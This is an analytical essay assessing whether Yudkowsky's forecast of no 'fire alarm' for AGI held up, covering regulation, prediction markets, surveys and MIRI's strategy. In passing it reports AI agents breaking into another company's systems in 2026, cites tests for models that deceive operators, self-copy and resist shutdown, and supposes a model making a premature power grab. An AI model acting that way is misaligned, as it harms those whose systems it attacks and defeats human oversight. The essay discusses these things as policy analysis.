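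His more general prediction, that rules would get stricter as AI became more capable, did badly in America at first. Models improved throughout 2024 and 2025, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked Biden's order. Schubert's narrower point has done better. In July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computers, rather like the medical AI in Hobbhahn's story, and the public did not forget it in a few days. Within three months OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped parts of their work, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House.

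Barnett worried more about clumsy AI rules than about missing ones. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks, even for people who did not then copy anything illegally. Some critics say this discouraged research on cryptography. He concluded that people concerned about AI should spend less effort on getting it regulated and more on making the regulation accurate.

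### Did advocates bring about the response?

One LessWrong reader drew nearly the opposite lesson, writing that the policies of 2023 "did not 'just happen'". People worried about AI safety had put a huge amount of work into them, the reader argued, and should now do more. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Barnett's essay, Siebe Rozendal wrote that effective altruists had done a lot of groundwork to give the concern credibility, so scientists such as Hinton and Bengio could read the arguments and speak openly about them.

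Another reader suggested looking at China, where worry about extinction from AI had less influence. China had brought in rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in 2023 on generative AI, including a requirement to test what models produce. The EU had also drafted its AI Act before the worry was widespread. These cases support Barnett's view that governments regulate a new technology by default. But a further reply pointed out that the Chinese testing standard defines misbehaviour very differently and does not focus on catastrophes. The reader who raised China thought that people worried about extinction had clearly influenced Biden's order, and that without them it would have looked more like the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was mainly about matters such as discrimination and privacy.

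So governments would probably have regulated AI anyway, but advocates seem to have greatly influenced whether the regulations mentioned loss of control. Barnett accepted that there was plenty of demand for regulation apart from worries about extinction, and that the task was to make that regulation effective.

The advocates still needed ChatGPT to get governments to listen. The OpenAI employee who criticised the pessimists that autumn suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. On this view, governments would not have listened much earlier, however good the arguments were. Hinton and Bengio both fit the rule, since each became more worried about the danger after coming to think AGI was closer.

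The 2017 essay's advice not to wait for an alarm could have been good even if its forecast was wrong. Yudkowsky thought that people who waited would never start working on the problem. Hinton and Bengio did, in effect, wait and then start, so waiting is not always hopeless. But they could draw on arguments that other people had worked out years earlier. If everyone had waited, ChatGPT would have alarmed people who had no clear account of what to fear and no policies ready to propose.

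### From attention to action

Some readers who agreed that governments had started paying attention doubted that much would follow. Harrison Durland asked Barnett how often a burst of political talk had led to real action. He feared that governments would delay and weaken their measures, or aim them at lesser dangers, and then move on to the next crisis. He still thought that the previous few weeks should make people less pessimistic. American policy over the next two years went much as he feared, though the EU's rules have lasted.

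Greg Colbourn was more troubled that nobody at the Bletchley summit seriously considered a moratorium. He thought any sane regulator would ban the building of AGI at once, since its developers accepted a risk of catastrophe at least a thousand times higher than people accept from nuclear power. An observer of the summit noticed that there was also almost no discussion of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and guessed that agents were still too mediocre for people to imagine the danger.

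That omission counts against one of Barnett's reasons for optimism, that "people think ahead". Less than three years later, agents broke into Hugging Face. But Britain's new safety institute did plan ahead for a related danger, announcing that it would test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves and adapt when people tried to stop them, although nobody had yet found a deceptively aligned model. A commenter, SammyDMartin, wrote that this had "empirically falsified" the idea that policymakers would not worry about deception. He was right, but that doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's essay was wrong, because the essay makes no prediction about tests for deception. He also thought the institute's plans came close to disproving the fear that superficial tests would reassure people. That was premature, because governments can set up an institute to study deception and still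 let developers rely on weak tests.

SammyDMartin offered a good explanation of why the pessimists had been surprised. They had seen for years that AI would transform the world, and they took governments' inaction as a sign of incompetence. He thought officials had not understood evidence that seemed obvious to specialists, and would act once they understood it, though not necessarily well. His explanation fits Biden's officials better than Trump's, who had much more evidence in 2025 and chose to do less.

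### How hard a problem must governments solve?

People who defend the forecast often say that governments have not done enough. Whether they are right depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Europe's rules might provide much of the protection needed if good engineering and some outside testing are enough, but even Biden's order and SB 1047 together would have been far too weak if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky believes.

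In 2022, Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied to readers who had listed cases where governments responded well, such as the year 2000 software fault and the asteroid search. He said that, from Soares's point of view, AGI was much harder than any of these, so people should see clear signs that at least one government could perform better than any ever had before they relied on governments. To explain the difference, he quoted Yudkowsky, who imagined nuclear bombs that produce more gold the higher their owner turns them up, until at some unpredictable setting they ignite the atmosphere. Great powers would find such bombs much harder to give up than real ones.

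Almost any realistic response to the warnings of 2023 would have failed Bensinger's standard. That standard may be right for deciding how worried to be, but it is a poor test of whether the forecast came true, because someone who rejects Yudkowsky's view of alignment has no reason to adopt it. Barnett, on the other side of the debate, acknowledged the same problem when he admitted that his disagreement with people who wanted a pause was often about how hard they thought alignment was, and had little to do with how society would respond.

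### What people bet on

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability, should be a fairer test, because traders have to agree on the question in advance. In October 2022, a reader of Soares's argument about COVID-19 linked to a market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI capabilities researchers start taking the risk more seriously by 2028. The probability was 7%. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and by the end of May 2023 Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement.

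If those two count as mainstream researchers, 7% was far too low. The answer is less clear for the average researcher. In the AI Impacts surveys, concern about extinction fell between 2022 and 2023, then rose in 2024. The market's terms also required that an event cause the change, and several years of better models may not count as one.

Another market, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, had stricter terms. A single event had to make more than two major AI organisations sharply change direction at the same time and put substantially more effort into alignment. At least two of these organisations had to come from a list of six: OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI, a Chinese institute. Several small events that changed attitudes gradually would not count. At one point, traders put the chance at 18%.

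One trader suggested that OpenAI's long wait before releasing GPT-4 might mean it was taking alignment more seriously. Another participant replied that the wait continued a gradual trend, and that no single event had caused it or changed how the other laboratories behaved. Events in 2026 came much closer to meeting the market's conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work in the weeks after the July break-in, but Anthropic is not on the market's list. A trader who correctly predicted that two leading companies would pause after an alarming incident could therefore still have lost the bet, unless the market's creator judged the other companies' actions generously.

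A third market was based on an even vaguer question, *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously by the end of 2026?* In the LessWrong post *Market*, its creator listed three likely requirements for a "yes". Leading AI companies had to acknowledge the existential risk openly and treat it as a central issue, someone had to make progress on stopping a single reckless developer, and Yann LeCun had to change his mind or lose much of his influence at Facebook. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's owner, at the end of 2025 to start his own company. His departure probably meets the third requirement, but it doesn't show whether people take the risk seriously.

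The market's creator kept the final decision. Safety researchers who thought the world was still not doing enough would have to convince the creator that the criteria had serious gaps or that the risk was worse than it seemed. This is a reasonable way to run a market on a vague question, but it meant traders were betting partly on one person's opinion of AI risk.

### What Yudkowsky has conceded

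In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky conceded a narrower point than the forecast. The day after Time published his call for a worldwide halt, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought governments very unlikely to adopt one. He had assumed that the idea had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. "Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said. The YouGov polls soon suggested that he had, though people who support a six-month pause may not support an indefinite one.

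This looks like a small case of the problem Yudkowsky described in 2017. He had misjudged what other people thought, and learning that they were more worried than he expected helped him to call publicly for a halt. He had predicted that nothing short of AGI would correct such misjudgements across the whole field. A single case can't refute that prediction, but it does show that people can discover hidden agreement by asking around, without any alarm.

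Yudkowsky conceded little else about governments. Patel asked whether anyone in government had contacted him in a way that suggested they understood the broad outline of the problem, and he said no. Patel then raised the worry about crying wolf and asked why campaigners should not save their appeal for a more frightening model, such as GPT-6. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what even GPT-5 would be able to do. By the time it arrived, he said, businesses might have built slightly weaker models into everything, which would make a halt harder. He thought waiting for the perfect political moment was too clever. His reply closely follows the essay's argument that people who wait for a better time to act cannot know when it will come.

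He also admitted that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond what he had thought this kind of AI could reach. A forum commenter reported that, in another interview, he said he was wrong to expect AI to skip quickly past the human level. If that report is accurate, it matters for the forecast because a longer period near human ability gives people more time to notice what is happening.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and that it wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. That May it gave its communications team the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. These choices suggest that MIRI thought some people could still hear a warning before AGI, but it may have chosen this work only as the best of several bad options. That would fit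 what Yudkowsky had told Patel, that he thought everyone was going to die and was describing what a saner planet would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the appeal to a general audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They ask for an international treaty to stop the development of superhuman AI. They think it is easy to predict how a race to build it would end, but hard to predict when. So Yudkowsky's view on timing has changed little since 2017. He wants people to act on the danger without first agreeing on how near it is.

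Bensinger had seen more promise in a change of culture than in a disaster. In 2022 he imagined a long podcast on AI risk catching on among machine-learning researchers and leading them to talk seriously and candidly at work about catastrophe. He thought such shifts were rare but could happen very fast, and that one might give humanity a real chance of survival. So even at MIRI, at least one person thought researchers might overcome the social barrier before AGI arrived.

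### Refutation now, confirmation later

Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time "before the end" when it was common knowledge that people could talk about AGI being imminent and act on it. One such time would refute the forecast, but no one can confirm it until AGI exists.

The lack of an agreed sign since 2017 supports Yudkowsky's forecast only to the extent that a sign would have been likely by now. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2037, and you start out 50% confident that no agreed sign will come first. Suppose also that a sign, if one is coming, is equally likely to appear in any of the 20 years from 2017. The chance that it would not appear in the first nine years is then 11 in 20, so seeing no sign by late 2026 should raise your confidence in Yudkowsky from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.55), or about 65%. But the evidence should be clearest shortly before AGI arrives. If a sign could come only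 in the last five years, its absence in the first nine is no evidence either way, and your confidence should stay at 50%.

About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI already exists. If they are right, claim 1 has come true, because AGI arrived while experts still disagreed by decades about when it would come. Most of their colleagues would say it is too early to judge the claim. Confirming the forecast would therefore require people to agree on what AGI is, and so far they have not.

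Yudkowsky's forecast can still be meaningful despite this asymmetry. Someone who predicts that a certain country will never have a female president is in the same position, and everyone understands the prediction. Still, it helps to say beforehand what would count as a refutation. Claims 1 and 2 would fail by any fair standard if a survey found that 80% of AI researchers expected AGI within ten years, that most of them favoured some burdensome measure because of it, and that most correctly guessed that their colleagues agreed. This would be true even if a few eminent sceptics disagreed.

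A warning could still come. *Preparing for a warning shot* traces the expectation that no warning will come largely to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and argues that the way companies develop AI has weakened the case for it. Developers now replace their models often. A model that wanted power might expect its successor to have different goals, and so make a clumsy attempt to seize power before it was able to succeed. People would see the attempt fail, which would be much harder to explain away than a high exam score. But it would mainly show that AI is dangerous, and people could still disagree about how long they had before a model succeeded.

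### Winning by changing the meaning of "alarm"

Much of the argument about 2023 is really about a word. The answer changes with each reasonable meaning of "fire alarm".

| Meaning of "fire alarm" | Had it happened by late 2026? | Whom this favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something that makes many more people worry about AI | Yes, in 2023 | Critics of the forecast |
| One event that makes several major AI companies change direction | Not in 2023; partly in July 2026 | Neither side clearly |
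| General agreement that AGI is near | No | Yudkowsky |
| Widely shared confidence that people can call for costly action without looking foolish | More than in 2017, but nobody has measured it | Neither side clearly |
| Something that leads governments to do enough | Not if alignment is very hard | Yudkowsky |

The meanings of "fire alarm" closest to Yudkowsky's text are agreement that AGI is near and confidence that it is safe to act. Critics tend to use the weakest meaning, that more people became worried, but Yudkowsky never denied that this would happen, and he expected well-known people to add their support. The most demanding meaning, which defenders are tempted to use, is that governments do enough. This goes beyond Yudkowsky's definition, which is based on what people know about each other, because a group can know that it is time to leave and still leave too slowly.

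A defender of the forecast can also insist that an alarm must be sudden, but that would be an unfair test. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning should be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected, because people get used to gradual changes. Those conditions are sensible for a warning meant to shock people into action. But Yudkowsky's sentence about looking around nervously describes a state of affairs and does not require an event to bring it about. If concern built up slowly over ten years until nearly everyone agreed that AGI was close, the kind of time he said would never come would have arrived without a sudden event.

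Critics can also avoid being proved wrong if they treat every sign of worry as agreement. In a June 2026 poll reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A critic could cite the 27% to show that the alarm has sounded, and a defender could cite the 6% to show that nobody has acted. The poll does not test either claim, because pollsters did not ask these voters when they expected AGI or what they thought other voters believed.

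Failure to act is evidence about claim 5, that institutions will not become competent after a shock, but it is almost no evidence about claim 1. Suppose every leading researcher agreed in 2030 that AGI was two years away, and Congress still passed nothing. Yudkowsky would have been wrong that there would be no agreed sign, but right about the institutions. Companies might also keep building then because they feared their rivals, so their behaviour would not show that anyone was embarrassed to act.

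A forecaster's rough estimate from 2022 suggests that a warning would be very unlikely to prevent disaster. The forecaster gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot. If one happened, there was a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan ready, then a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get it adopted, and then a 5% chance that the plan would turn a doomed future into a good one. Multiplying these gives about 0.66%. The last three numbers are guesses about preparation, influence and the difficulty of alignment. Even if a warning were certain, the total would be only 0.88%.

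European governments passed binding rules for the most capable models while experts still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. This weakens claim 5, at least for Europe, but does not affect claim 1.
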